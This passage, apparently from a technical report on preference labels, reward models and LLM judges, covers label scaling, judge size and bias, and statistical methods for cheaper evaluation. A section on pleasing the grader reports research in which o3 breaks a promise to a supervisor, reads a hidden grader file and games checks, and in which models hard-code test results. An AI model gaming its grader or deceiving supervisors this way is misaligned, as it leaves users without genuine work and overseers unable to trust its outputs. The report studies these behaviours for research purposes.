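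It does show that developers need to buy a minimum number of labels. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Under the training rule described earlier, a model that gives every response a 50% chance of winning has an average penalty of ln 2, or 0.693. With 2,000 comparisons, the penalty was 0.686. A developer can't make up for a shortage of labels by reusing the ones it has. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons lowered the penalty only to 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

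Larger models did not cross this threshold much sooner, although the researchers, who worked at OpenAI, mention that other results there contradicted this. Newer models may need fewer labels. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a judge that improved between 1,000 and 3,000 training samples and then levelled off, even with 20,000. It worked from written criteria for each comparison, which made the task much easier. The choice of pairs also matters. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), a reward model learned as much from 2,048 comparisons that drew on 16 responses per prompt as from 8,192 that drew on two.

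Above the threshold, Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models generally improved faster with more data, the opposite of what Shen and colleagues found. Random error in the labels could explain the difference. Gao and colleagues' labels had none, so a capable model could keep improving. Human labels contain some choices that nobody could predict. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed with the company's researchers only about 63% of the time. This unpredictability limits accuracy, and a large model may get close to the limit with a fraction of the data.

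Labels also help more if the developer buys them in stages. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the training into k rounds, and training a new reward model on fresh labels before each one, raises the final gold reward by βd log k (about 1.4βd for four rounds), because each reward model has to cover only part of the distance. They derived this from their formula and did not test it. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first, which presumably takes as many labels each time, so four rounds could cost four times as much.

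### The most that labels can add

Four years later, Aouad and colleagues worked out how the number of labels fits into this picture. They show that the gain in true quality grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows.

The argument treats training as picking the best response from a random sample. Suppose each possible response has a fixed true quality, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. On average, the best of N responses then exceeds the mean quality by at most σ√(2 log N). This limit is 3.0σ for 100 responses and 4.3σ for 10,000, so sampling a hundred times as many responses raises it by only about 41%.

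A pile of M comparisons contains at most 2M different responses, and the developer has no information about any others. If a fraction p of responses would make sense as answers to a given prompt, the developer can do no better than pick the best of about 2pM responses, so the gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The permitted divergence also limits the gain. A policy that must stay within a divergence of K from its starting point can do roughly as well as picking the best of e^K responses from the starting policy, which gives a gain of at most σ√(2K). The lower of the two limits determines the result.

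A simple procedure comes close to the label limit. The developer takes about √(2M) responses and has annotators compare every pair, using all M comparisons to produce a complete ranking. For each prompt, the policy picks the highest-ranked response that fits. The gain grows as the square root of the logarithm of the number of responses, so using √(2M) responses instead of 2M halves the logarithm and reduces the gain only by a factor of about √2.

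The practical advice is therefore to let K grow with log(pM). Allowing less divergence wastes some of the information in the labels, while allowing more risks overoptimization.

The limit is proportional to the square root of log(1 + 2pM), where M is the number of labels, so it rises slowly as labels are added. If p = 1, meaning that every labelled response is a possible answer to every prompt, going from 10,000 labels to 100,000 raises the limit by about 11%. At $1.30 each, the 90,000 extra labels cost $117,000. If only one response in a thousand is relevant to a given prompt, the same purchase raises the limit by 32%. Extra labels are therefore worth more to a developer whose users ask about many unrelated things.

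Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with their 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. They used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached with up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80% for a curve based on √M and 57% for a straight line. The results were similar for the larger reward models and for a method that approximates reinforcement learning. Adding random error that flipped about a third of the labels made the fit only slightly worse.

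The exact shape of the curve is less certain than those figures suggest. A curve based on plain log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest model, and with random error it fit marginally better than √(log M). Under both curves, each extra label adds less than the one before.

Returns from buying more labels could diminish more slowly in practice than this experiment indicates, because the researchers used 300 comparisons for every prompt. Their smallest dataset covered only two prompts and their largest covered 1,000. A developer who paid for 300,000 human labels would normally spread them over many more prompts. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found that adding new prompts to a reward model's training data helped more than adding responses to existing ones.

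The formula does not include the reward model's size, because the limit holds however the developer turns the labels into scores. But the theory assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, and that the developer starts with no idea which responses are good. Real reward models start as language models trained on a great deal of human writing. A larger one starts with better estimates of which responses are good and generalizes more from one response to another, which plausibly explains why size can add something that labels alone do not.

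### From the reward model to the policy

Experiments disagree about how much of a reward model's improvement carries over to the policy trained with it. Hou and colleagues trained reward models with 9 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same data, about 60% of it mathematics and code, and used each to train a 9-billion-parameter policy. The larger reward model brought only modest gains, but there was little to gain overall. With the smaller reward model and four responses per prompt, training raised the policy's average score on five tests of reasoning and knowledge from 50.7 to 52.3.

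Reinforcement learning captured only part of the improvement that the reward models could provide. Scores rose much more when Hou and colleagues used the same reward models for best-of-n sampling. In such cases, a better training method might be a better use of money than more labels or a larger reward model. Larger policies also gained less than smaller ones from a reward model of fixed size, as Gao and colleagues had found. Even so, Hou and colleagues consider a larger reward model cost-effective, and they recommend collecting as much varied data for it as possible.

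Size made a much bigger difference in creative writing. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters on about 21,800 pairs of stories from Reddit. A gold judge with 32 billion parameters labelled the pairs and rated the policies trained with the smaller judges. When the smaller judges gave verdicts without reasoning, the policy's rating rose by 136 Elo points with each doubling of the judge's size, equivalent to a win rate of about 69%. It rose by 176 points, or a win rate of about 73%, with each doubling of the policy's own size.

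Enlarging the judge still helped once it was larger than the policy. A 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 1,467 points over its five best results with a judge of its own size, and 1,630 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. Keeping the small judge and doubling the policy to 8 billion parameters gave 1,645. Making the judge 3.5 times as large therefore raised the score nearly as much as doubling the policy. For a product with many users, the larger judge is likely to be cheaper, because the developer pays for it only during training, while a larger policy costs more every time someone uses it.

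These gains were measured by a single gold judge from the same model family as the judges and policies in the experiment. It was trained on votes on Reddit stories and agreed with those votes 79% of the time. A high rating from it did not guarantee good writing. In one case, 94% of a top-rated policy's stories began with the same line. Someone who read a few of them in a row would notice immediately, but the judge could not detect the pattern because it saw only one pair at a time.

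A different test provides some support for larger reward models. Wang and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter policy write 256 responses to each prompt in Arena Hard, a benchmark that uses a judge model to determine win rates. Their 72-billion-parameter reward model picked clearly better responses than their 7-billion-parameter one. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the difference appeared only after a correction for length.

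Exchange rates based on accuracy are useful for planning only if accuracy predicts how good the policy will be. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that it does. In their experiments, two reward models with the same average penalty on test pairs were about equally robust under best-of-n sampling, whether they reached that penalty through size or data. But Raychev and colleagues saved copies of one judge during its training and used each copy to train a policy. The copy that agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of test pairs produced a better policy than a later copy that agreed on 82.3%. That three-point gap is as large as the gain Bai and colleagues' formula predicts from eight times as many labels. Before paying for a large order of labels or a much larger reward model, a developer can train a small policy with each option and have people compare the results.

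## When is a larger or longer-reasoning judge worth its price?

A reward model and a judge often start out as the same language model, but a judge keeps its ability to generate text. It can therefore use what it learned in pretraining without any purchased preference labels, apply the developer's written standard, and reason longer about hard comparisons. A reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so scoring it again adds no information.

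Small judges aren't very accurate without fine-tuning. In the creative-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter judge with no fine-tuning agreed with the gold judge on 60% of story pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Good written criteria can help a judge. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write criteria for each comparison and kept only those that led to the correct verdict. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, the filtered criteria raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2-27B from 59% to 68% and GPT-4o's own accuracy from 76% to 78%. GPT-4o gained nothing from its unfiltered criteria. Because the filter used the correct answers, these gains are probably near the most that criteria could add.

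The same team at DeepSeek also built a reward model and a judge from Gemma-2-27B, using the same training data as far as possible. The reward model did better on comparisons with checkable answers (67% against 60%), and the judge on a test of helpfulness and harmlessness (69% against 58%). Their averages over all the tests were about a point apart, so being able to write doesn't by itself make a judge the better purchase.

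### A larger judge

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared small and leading judges on the same pairs. Five small judges with 4 to 9 billion parameters were right on 66% of 400 pairs from RewardBench 2, while GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92%. On 300 pairs from the SafeRLHF safety data, the small judges averaged 65% and the three leading ones only 71%. The leading models are newer as well as larger, so size accounts for only part of either gap.

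The larger judge is a much better value on pairs like those in RewardBench 2 than on pairs like those in SafeRLHF. Suppose it costs six cents a pair, as GPT-4 did in the 2023 estimate, and the small judge costs a twentieth of a cent. Judging 100,000 pairs then costs $6,000 instead of $50. If the pairs resemble RewardBench 2, the larger judge gets 26,000 more of them right, at about 23 cents for each extra correct verdict. If they resemble SafeRLHF, it gets 6,000 more right, at about 99 cents each, which is not much less than the $1.30 price of a crowdworker's label.

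The difference likely arises because many RewardBench 2 pairs test things a small model cannot do, such as spotting a false statement or checking that a response followed exact instructions. In the safety data, more of the disagreement may come from the annotators' values, which a more capable model doesn't know any better. A developer can find out which case applies by buying 300 trusted labels for about $390 and comparing both judges against them. That sample is large enough to tell a 26-point gain from a 6-point one.

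### More votes

The easiest way to spend more on each verdict is to ask a judge several times and combine its answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a judge that writes its own criteria, criticises each response and gives it a mark out of ten. Its average score over several reward model tests was 67.9 with one answer per verdict, 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32. The first seven extra answers added 2.7 points, and the next 24 added 0.4.

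Votes from the same judge tend to be wrong together, which would explain why the gain fades so quickly. If the errors of n votes have an average correlation of ρ, their average is about as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. However many votes the developer buys, this number can never exceed 1/ρ. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.21 across ten judges, made from five small models with two styles of instruction each, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Two copies of a judge that differed only in the random seed used in training had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39.

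If votes have a correlation of 0.37, the average of eight is as precise as the average of 2.2 independent votes. With 32 votes the equivalent rises to 2.6, and with an unlimited number it reaches only 2.7. The formula doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote, but DeepSeek's results flatten in a similar way.

Filtering out unreliable votes improved the score more than adding votes did. The DeepSeek team trained a second model to recognise unreliable votes and kept the better half of the votes. With this filter, eight votes scored 72.0, one point more than 32 votes without it.

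They also found that 32 votes from the 27-billion-parameter judge roughly matched one verdict from a 671-billion-parameter model on RewardBench, and concluded that extra computation per verdict can improve results more than extra size. However, the larger model, DeepSeek-V3, uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so 32 votes from the smaller judge take about 23 times as much arithmetic if the verdicts are equally long. The smaller judge needs much less memory, which matters to a developer who runs its own hardware. A developer who pays by the token would usually do better to buy one verdict from the larger model.

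### Longer reasoning

Reasoning is expensive because it adds written tokens, which made up nearly three-quarters of the judging cost in the 2026 bill for synthetic helpfulness data. The benefits vary. DeepSeek-R1, which its developers trained to reason at length, did worse on 300 RewardBench comparisons than a 236-billion-parameter judge without that training. But on fixed tests, Raychev and colleagues found that at every size, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered immediately.

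When the judges were used to train policies, the ranking usually reversed. Judges that answered immediately produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. Across all eight, their policies' peak ratings averaged 126 Elo points higher, equivalent to a win rate of about 67%. Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further from their peak by the end of training, dropping 130 points on average, compared with 60 for policies trained with the immediate judges.

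This is weaker evidence against reasoning than it looks, because the gold judge also answered without reasoning and may have shared preferences with the judges that did the same. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods. Another model, Qwen3-235B, compared the resulting stories in two of the settings and preferred those from the non-reasoning side in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to even to show which side was better. Still, nothing in the experiment shows that the extra reasoning led to a better policy.

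Some judges use the extra computation to look for evidence, for example by running code or searching the web. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares five judges that use tools or several rounds of checking with three that only reason, all built on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. TIR-Judge, which runs code, scored 84% on RM-Bench, ten points above the best judge that only reasons. On JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct, it scored 67%, against 65% to 68% for the judges that only reason. The other four judges that use tools or several rounds of checking scored between 45% and 52% on JudgeBench. These tests consist of fixed pairs of responses, so finding outside evidence may not improve a judge's score. The case for tools is better when the verdict depends on something the response doesn't show, such as whether a program runs.

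### Fine-tuning a small judge

The third way to pay for a better judge is to train a small one on labels. Raychev and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts to raise their 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold judge from 60% to 83%. The gain depended on the training method as well as the labels, since training the small judge to imitate a 32-billion-parameter model's written reasoning reached only 65%.

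Fine-tuning the judge also improved the policy, at least when the judge answered immediately. A 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at 961 Elo points when trained with the fine-tuned judge and 476 with the untuned one. With reasoning judges, fine-tuning gave a higher peak, but the policy ended training slightly below the one trained with the untuned judge (501 against 542).

Human labels for the 21,800 training pairs would cost about $28,000 at $1.30 each. The experiment used almost-free labels from the gold judge instead, so the 83% measures agreement with another model, not with people.

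*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a much cheaper option. The researchers paid $2.43 for 3,766 GPT-4o verdicts on whether responses met particular criteria, then used them to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal representation of a text. They attached the probe to a 1.7-billion-parameter model and compared it with an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts. At the point of comparison, the probe had used 2.3 hours of judging time and the larger judge 25. The policy trained with the probe also scored higher on science questions, at 0.643 against 0.594 for the policy trained with the larger judge.

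The probe clearly saves judging time, but GPT-4o also assigned those final scores, so the probe's advantage in quality may partly reflect a policy that had learned what GPT-4o scores highly. For a more credible test, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends a separate judge, human labels kept out of training, or an answer that a program can check.

### How long a fine-tuned judge lasts

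A fine-tuned judge, like the labels it learned from, can lose value as the policy changes.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges with 8 to 24 billion parameters to pick the correct one of two answers to a maths problem. The training answers came from models that solved 17% to 26% of the problems. The researchers then tested the judges on answers from newer models that solved 42% to 50%. The models that wrote the answers all came out between June 2024 and March 2025, so the test covers less than a year of progress.

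The old judges were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on the newer models' answers. Some of that drop may occur because stronger models' mistakes are harder for any judge to spot. On the same test, where both sets of judges face equally hard answers, judges trained on the newer answers scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher than the old ones, which is the accuracy the developer loses by not retraining.

Updating a judge was also fairly cheap. Further training on newer answers brought two of the three judges within a point of judges trained on those answers from scratch. The updated judges remained usable on older models' answers, with changes ranging from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1.

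Unfamiliar questions lowered the judges' performance more than newer models did. Most of the judges did worse on questions they had not seen in training than on new answers to familiar questions, by as much as 10.2 points. A developer buying labels for a judge should therefore spread them over many questions and reserve some money for an update within the year. The new labels for maths can come from known answers, but people have to supply them for creative writing or advice, so a fine-tuned judge costs more to maintain for those tasks. A prompted judge needs no such update, although the developer still has to check that it can handle a stronger policy's mistakes.

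### Biases that size does not remove

Accuracy doesn't show whether a judge's errors are systematic, and a policy can learn to exploit systematic errors. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, measured such errors by altering comparisons from HelpSteer3 in ways that should not affect the verdict, such as making the worse response longer or adding a note claiming that most people prefer it. The bias score is the percentage of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong after the change.

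Qwen3-8B had an overall bias score of 22.2, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, scored 10.2. The table also includes Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model built on Qwen3-8B. The averages, calculated from the published scores, cover only the nine changes that apply to a reward model, which reads one response at a time.

| Change | Qwen3-8B | Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3-8B) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
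|---|---|---|---|
| Worse response placed first | 45.8 | – | 9.6 |
| Worse response made longer | 41.2 | 12.5 | 11.2 |
| Worse response agrees with or flatters the user | 26.9 | 10.5 | 8.1 |
| Worse response given attractive formatting | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| Note claims that most people prefer the worse response | 21.7 | – | 19.5 |
| Average of nine changes | 20.8 | 11.4 | 8.5 |
| Average of all twelve changes | 22.2 | – | 10.2 |

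The larger judge is much less sensitive than the smaller one to order and length, but it does only slightly better when told what most people prefer. It is just as biased by attractive formatting, so moving from Qwen3-8B to Claude would not help a developer correct a policy that has started to fill its answers with headings and bold type.

Training on preference labels gave most of the same improvement without a larger model. On the nine changes, Skywork-Reward-V2 closed about three-quarters of the gap between Qwen3-8B and Claude. The training data has to be good, though. Four older judges fine-tuned to write verdicts had bias scores of 24 to 42, all worse than the untuned Qwen3-8B. Accuracy was also a poor guide to bias, since two reward models that were each right on 83% of the unaltered pairs had bias scores of 11.4 and 23.3.

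More recent judges have other faults. For *EuroExec* (2026), Arnal, Denfir and colleagues asked 47 business experts to write 413 questions about decisions that European executives face, such as when to consult a German works council. The experts spent more than 4,000 hours grading answers from six models, with two experts on each answer. DeepSeek v4-Pro then graded the same answers.

The AI judge ranked the six models in the same order as the experts but exaggerated the differences between them. On a scale of 1 to 5, the experts gave the best model, Fable 5, an average of 4.14 and the weakest, Mistral Large, 3.04. The judge gave them 4.54 and 2.72, a gap about 65% wider. A developer could rely on this judge to pick the best of the six models but not to decide whether the best one is worth twice the price.

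When ranking the answers to each question, the judge agreed with an individual expert more than two experts agreed with each other. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.47 between the judge and one expert and 0.34 between two experts. Arnal and colleagues dismiss this as an artefact of the judge's more extreme scores, but stretching the scores cannot raise a correlation that uses only the order of the answers. A simpler explanation is that each expert has quirks, which lower the agreement between any two of them, while the judge is closer to the average expert. If so, one verdict from the judge could be a better guide to the typical expert than one human label, even though the judge's scores need correcting against human ones.

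### Errors that the judge and policy share

Suppose a policy learned a false claim about a drug in pretraining and repeats it in an answer. A judge that learned the same claim will approve the answer, and training will make the policy more likely to repeat the claim.

Leading models share many of their errors. The three leading judges that Hossain and colleagues tested were each wrong on about 8% of the RewardBench 2 pairs. If their errors were independent, a second judge would repeat 8% of the first one's errors. The measured correlation was 0.56, and with equal error rates the share it repeats is

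0.08 + 0.56 × (1 − 0.08) ≈ 0.60

On these figures, the second judge misses about 60% of the mistakes it might have caught. This calculation is for two judges choosing between the same responses. The errors of a policy writing an answer and a judge reading it may overlap less, but both learn from similar text, so there is little reason to expect their errors to be independent.

Buying the judge from another company may not help much. Errors correlated at 0.42 between leading judges from different companies and at 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer, and also between accurate models. Both studies suggest that this overlap grows as models improve, so although a better judge makes fewer errors, another good model is less likely to catch those that remain.

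Small judges make different mistakes from leading ones, with a correlation of only 0.07 between the two. A group of six leading and five small judges was worth 3.8 independent ones, twice as many as the six leading judges alone. But the small judges also cast many wrong votes. On RewardBench 2, the mixed group's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok. On the safety data, the mixed group did best, at 71.3% against 68.0%. Adding small, cheap judges makes sense mainly where the leading ones aren't much more accurate.

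### Training a policy to please its grader

A policy can overoptimize against its grader without learning anything about it, but it can also learn to aim for whatever it predicts the grader will reward.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3. They tested versions saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that trained the model's capabilities and included no safety training. Aiming to help and aiming for a high score lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards helpfulness, so the researchers had to separate the two aims.

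They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents, such as articles and papers. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then faced a coding task they could complete only with that tool. The first copy should keep its promise more often if the model acts on what its developers want, and the second should if the model acts on what the grader rewards.

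The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the run.

The same pattern appeared with harmless preferences, such as which of two coding styles to use. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers. When the documents set two other authorities, such as users and developers, against each other, behaviour changed little during the run, so the model had not simply become more obedient.

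In one example the researchers picked out, a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt revealed that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary of the work, point out that this tendency may be hard to train away. A model that has learned to please the grader will behave well whenever it thinks the grader rewards good behaviour, so training has nothing to correct.

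The released o3 had further training, and one run is not enough to establish how common the problem is. Still, the problem limits the benefit of a better judge. A more accurate judge rewards fewer bad responses, which is worth paying for, but the policy can still learn to follow the judge instead of the user, and developers cannot tell from a high judge score whether that has happened.

### Checkable tasks and written rubrics

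Developers can try to leave the judge less room for error. On some tasks, a program can check the result, for example by running tests on code. On others, an expert can write a rubric that lists specific requirements, so the judge only has to decide whether a response meets each one.

The EuroExec experts agreed more when they marked answers against a checklist (a correlation of 0.52) than when they gave general scores (0.29). Rubrics also split judging into small questions, which is probably why a 1.7-billion-parameter model could handle the task.

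Even so, the judge's errors remain systematic. The AI judge in EuroExec marked all six models lower than the experts did on the checklists, by about 1 percentage point for the best and 11 for the weakest. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper models built only to make decisions, and both kinds also marked work lower than the human raters did. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the cheaper judges, even when they reasoned at length. Passing a cheap judge's doubtful cases to a more expensive one therefore brought only small gains.

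Headings and flattery don't affect the scores given by a program that checks answers, but a policy can still pass its checks without doing the task. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current models routinely write expected test results into their code instead of solving the problem. In another of the o3 examples, the model found the grader's code in a hidden file and added an unrelated pattern to its program because the grader checked for it. The broken promises also came from a coding task. A program could have confirmed that the model finished the work, but it would have given full marks to the versions that lied.

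Checks and rubrics work best for the parts of quality that someone has specified. For the rest, a developer can compare the training judge's scores for the policy with the verdicts of people who had no part in the training. Using a second AI judge instead of people costs less, but if it shares 60% of the first judge's errors, it will confirm many gains that people would reject.

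## How many human labels can a judge save when a model is being evaluated?

People who had no part in training a policy give the most trustworthy verdict on it, but a developer who tests a new version every week will want to buy as few of their labels as possible. Even a biased judge can reduce the number needed if the developer uses its verdicts to make the estimate from a small set of human labels more precise, rather than letting the judge decide the result.

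This improves a measurement, usually of a win rate or a share of correct answers, but not the policy being measured. It also assumes the human labels are correct, so any systematic error in them remains in the result.

### Correcting the judge with a small sample

Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs of responses, one in each pair from a new model and one from the old, and can afford human labels for 500 of them. (The percentages are invented.)

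1. The judge compares all 10,000 pairs and prefers the new model in 62%.
2. People label 500 pairs, drawn at random, and prefer the new model in 54%.
3. On those same 500 pairs, the judge preferred the new model in 59%, so it was 5 points too generous.
4. The developer subtracts the 5 points from 62% and reports a win rate of 57%.

The new model's win rate under the judge was 3 points lower on the 500 pairs than on all 10,000, which suggests that the random draw included too many pairs where the new model did badly. Adding those 3 points to the 54% from the human labels also gives 57%.

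Statisticians published this method in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, point out that an equivalent method dates from 2018, when the automatic metrics available improved efficiency by only about 10%. If Y is the human label (1 for the new model, 0 for the old) and J is the judge's verdict on the same scale, the estimate is

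win rate = (mean of Y over n labelled pairs) + λ × (mean of J over all N pairs − mean of J over the n labelled pairs)

The example used λ = 1. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is unbiased with that weight, however few labels there are. A poor judge can still make the estimate imprecise by adding more noise than it removes. Setting λ to the covariance of Y and J divided by the variance of J fixes this by giving a weak judge less weight. A useless judge gets a weight of zero, which leaves the plain average of the human labels.

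With the best weight, the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard error) is

σ² × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N]

where σ² is the variance of a single human label and ρ is the correlation between human labels and judge scores. The two terms come from splitting each label into a part that the judge's score predicts and a remainder that it doesn't. The predictable part makes up a share ρ² of the variance, and the developer can average it over all N pairs. The remainder is visible only where a person gave a label, so it averages over n.

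With unlimited judge scores, the second term disappears, and n labels give an estimate as precise as n/(1 − ρ²) labels would without the judge. The multiplier 1/(1 − ρ²) is called the sample efficiency factor. It is 1.33 for a correlation of 0.5, 1.96 for 0.7 and 5.3 for 0.9. The factor is finite unless the judge predicts human labels perfectly.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, rearranges the formula to plan a study. If a study would need 200 expert ratings without a judge, and the judge's ρ² is 0.7, then 65 ratings and 2,000 judge scores are enough. However many scores are added, the study still needs at least 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60 ratings. When ρ² is 0.1, adding scores barely helps. For a study that would otherwise need 100 ratings, doubling the scores from 200 to 400 lowers the requirement only from 95 ratings to 92.

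### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better than this one if the labels come from a random sample, answers are scored only as right or wrong, and the method ignores the content of the prompts. They also limit how much a judge can save when it is no better than the model it grades, which is usually the case when a new leading model comes out. If the judge's grades are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are, ρ² is at most ½, so the judge can save at most half the labels.

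The reason is that a good model makes few mistakes, and a judge of similar ability makes about as many mistakes of its own in looking for them. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge grades 900 of the 1,000 answers correctly. The saving depends on where the judge's 100 errors fall:

- If it rejects all 100 wrong answers and also 100 right ones, ρ² is 0.44 and each label goes 1.8 times as far.
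- If it misses 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones, ρ² is 0.20 and each label goes 1.25 times as far.
- If it approves everything, it gives no information and saves no labels.

The judge agrees with the truth 90% of the time in all three cases, so agreement is a poor guide to how many labels a judge will save.

The limit applies to tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. It rises as the judge gets better than the model, and a judge that makes half as many errors as the model can reduce the number of labels needed by up to a factor of four. If the model instead gets right everything the judge does, and more, the reduction on a two-option task is at most a factor of 1.125.

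Dorner and colleagues calculated the factor for the leading models of 2024. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, they used one model's answers as the answer key for another. The factor stayed below two, often well below, except when strong models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of a right-or-wrong grade raised the factor, but it was still below two when Llama 3.1 405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5. On MT-Bench, where experts and GPT-4 compared chat responses from six models, the factor came close to two for some models but never exceeded it.

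The theorem itself rarely covers a win rate. A new model might beat a reference 55% of the time while the judge agrees with people on 85% of the pairs, so the judge's agreement is higher than the model's score, and the limit doesn't apply. A simpler calculation does. If each model wins half the comparisons and the judge is equally likely to err in either direction, then Y and J both have a variance of ¼. They are both 1 in a share a/2 of the pairs, where a is the judge's accuracy. Their covariance is a/2 − ¼, and dividing by ¼ gives

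ρ = 2a − 1

An 85%-accurate judge therefore has a correlation of 0.7 and a factor of 1.96. GPT-4 agreed with the MT-Bench experts about 85% of the time, so the results there are close to what the calculation predicts.

Today's judges can do better on some tasks. Hossain and colleagues' leading judges reached 92% accuracy on RewardBench 2, which would cut the number of human labels needed by a factor of 3.4. But they reached 71% on the SafeRLHF safety pairs, which would cut it by a factor of only 1.2.

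### Why high agreement can still give the wrong ranking

A developer who only wants to know which model is best can skip the human labels and rank models by the judge's scores if the judge's bias is the same for every model. However, nothing guarantees that it is.

Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with people 85% of the time can misstate a model's score by up to 15 points in either direction. If it overrates one model by 15 points and underrates another by the same amount, it can reverse a true gap of nearly 30 points. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so a judge would have to agree with people more than 99% of the time to guarantee ranking them in the right order.

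When a judge gets a question wrong, it marks correct answers as errors, so a model that outperforms the judge loses points on questions it answered correctly. On a two-option task, if every model in a group is strictly better than the judge, the judge ranks them exactly backwards. This is a worst case, but something similar happened when Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, graded the ten best models on that exam. Its ranking differed greatly from the true one.

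Random errors distort rankings much less. Dorner and colleagues also simulated a judge that was only 60% accurate but erred at random, and it ranked the models almost perfectly. A judge that agrees with people less often can therefore rank models better, if its errors don't depend on which model it is grading.

### The cheapest mix of labels and scores

The formula for the variance also shows how to divide an evaluation budget. Let a human label cost c_h and a judge score c_j, so that the budget is B = c_h·n + c_j·N. An extra dollar spent on labels buys 1/c_h labels and lowers the bracketed part of the variance by (1 − ρ²)/(c_h·n²). An extra dollar spent on scores lowers it by ρ²/(c_j·N²). The budget is best spent when the two are equal, which gives

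N/n = √[ρ²/(1 − ρ²) × c_h/c_j]

Putting this ratio back into the variance gives the lowest value that the budget can buy:

(σ²/B) × [√(c_h(1 − ρ²)) + √(c_j·ρ²)]²

With labels alone, it would be (σ²/B) × c_h.

At roughly the 2026 prices given earlier, a label costs $1.30 and a score from an 85%-accurate judge costs $0.01. The ratio is then √(0.49/0.51 × 130), or about 11 scores for each label. Eleven scores cost 11 cents, so about 92% of the money still goes to human labels. The bracketed term comes to (0.814 + 0.070)², or 0.782, compared with 1.30 for labels alone, so the variance falls by about 40%.

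A developer with $1,300 could buy either 1,000 human labels or about 920 human labels and 10,300 judge scores. The second plan is as precise as 1,660 human labels, which would cost about $2,160. For a model that wins half its comparisons, the standard error of the win rate is 1.6 percentage points under the first plan and 1.2 under the second.

The table repeats the calculation for other judges, with labels at $1.30 throughout. The 71% and 92% rows are for the leading judges on the safety pairs and on RewardBench 2.

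| Judge's accuracy | Price per score | Scores per label | Share of budget spent on people | Cut in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | $0.01 | 5 | 96% | 11% |
| 71% | $0.06 | 2 | 91% | Under 1% |
| 85% | $0.01 | 11 | 92% | 40% |
| 92% | $0.06 | 7 | 75% | 48% |
| 95% | $0.01 | 24 | 85% | 73% |
| 95% | $0.185 | 5 | 56% | 40% |

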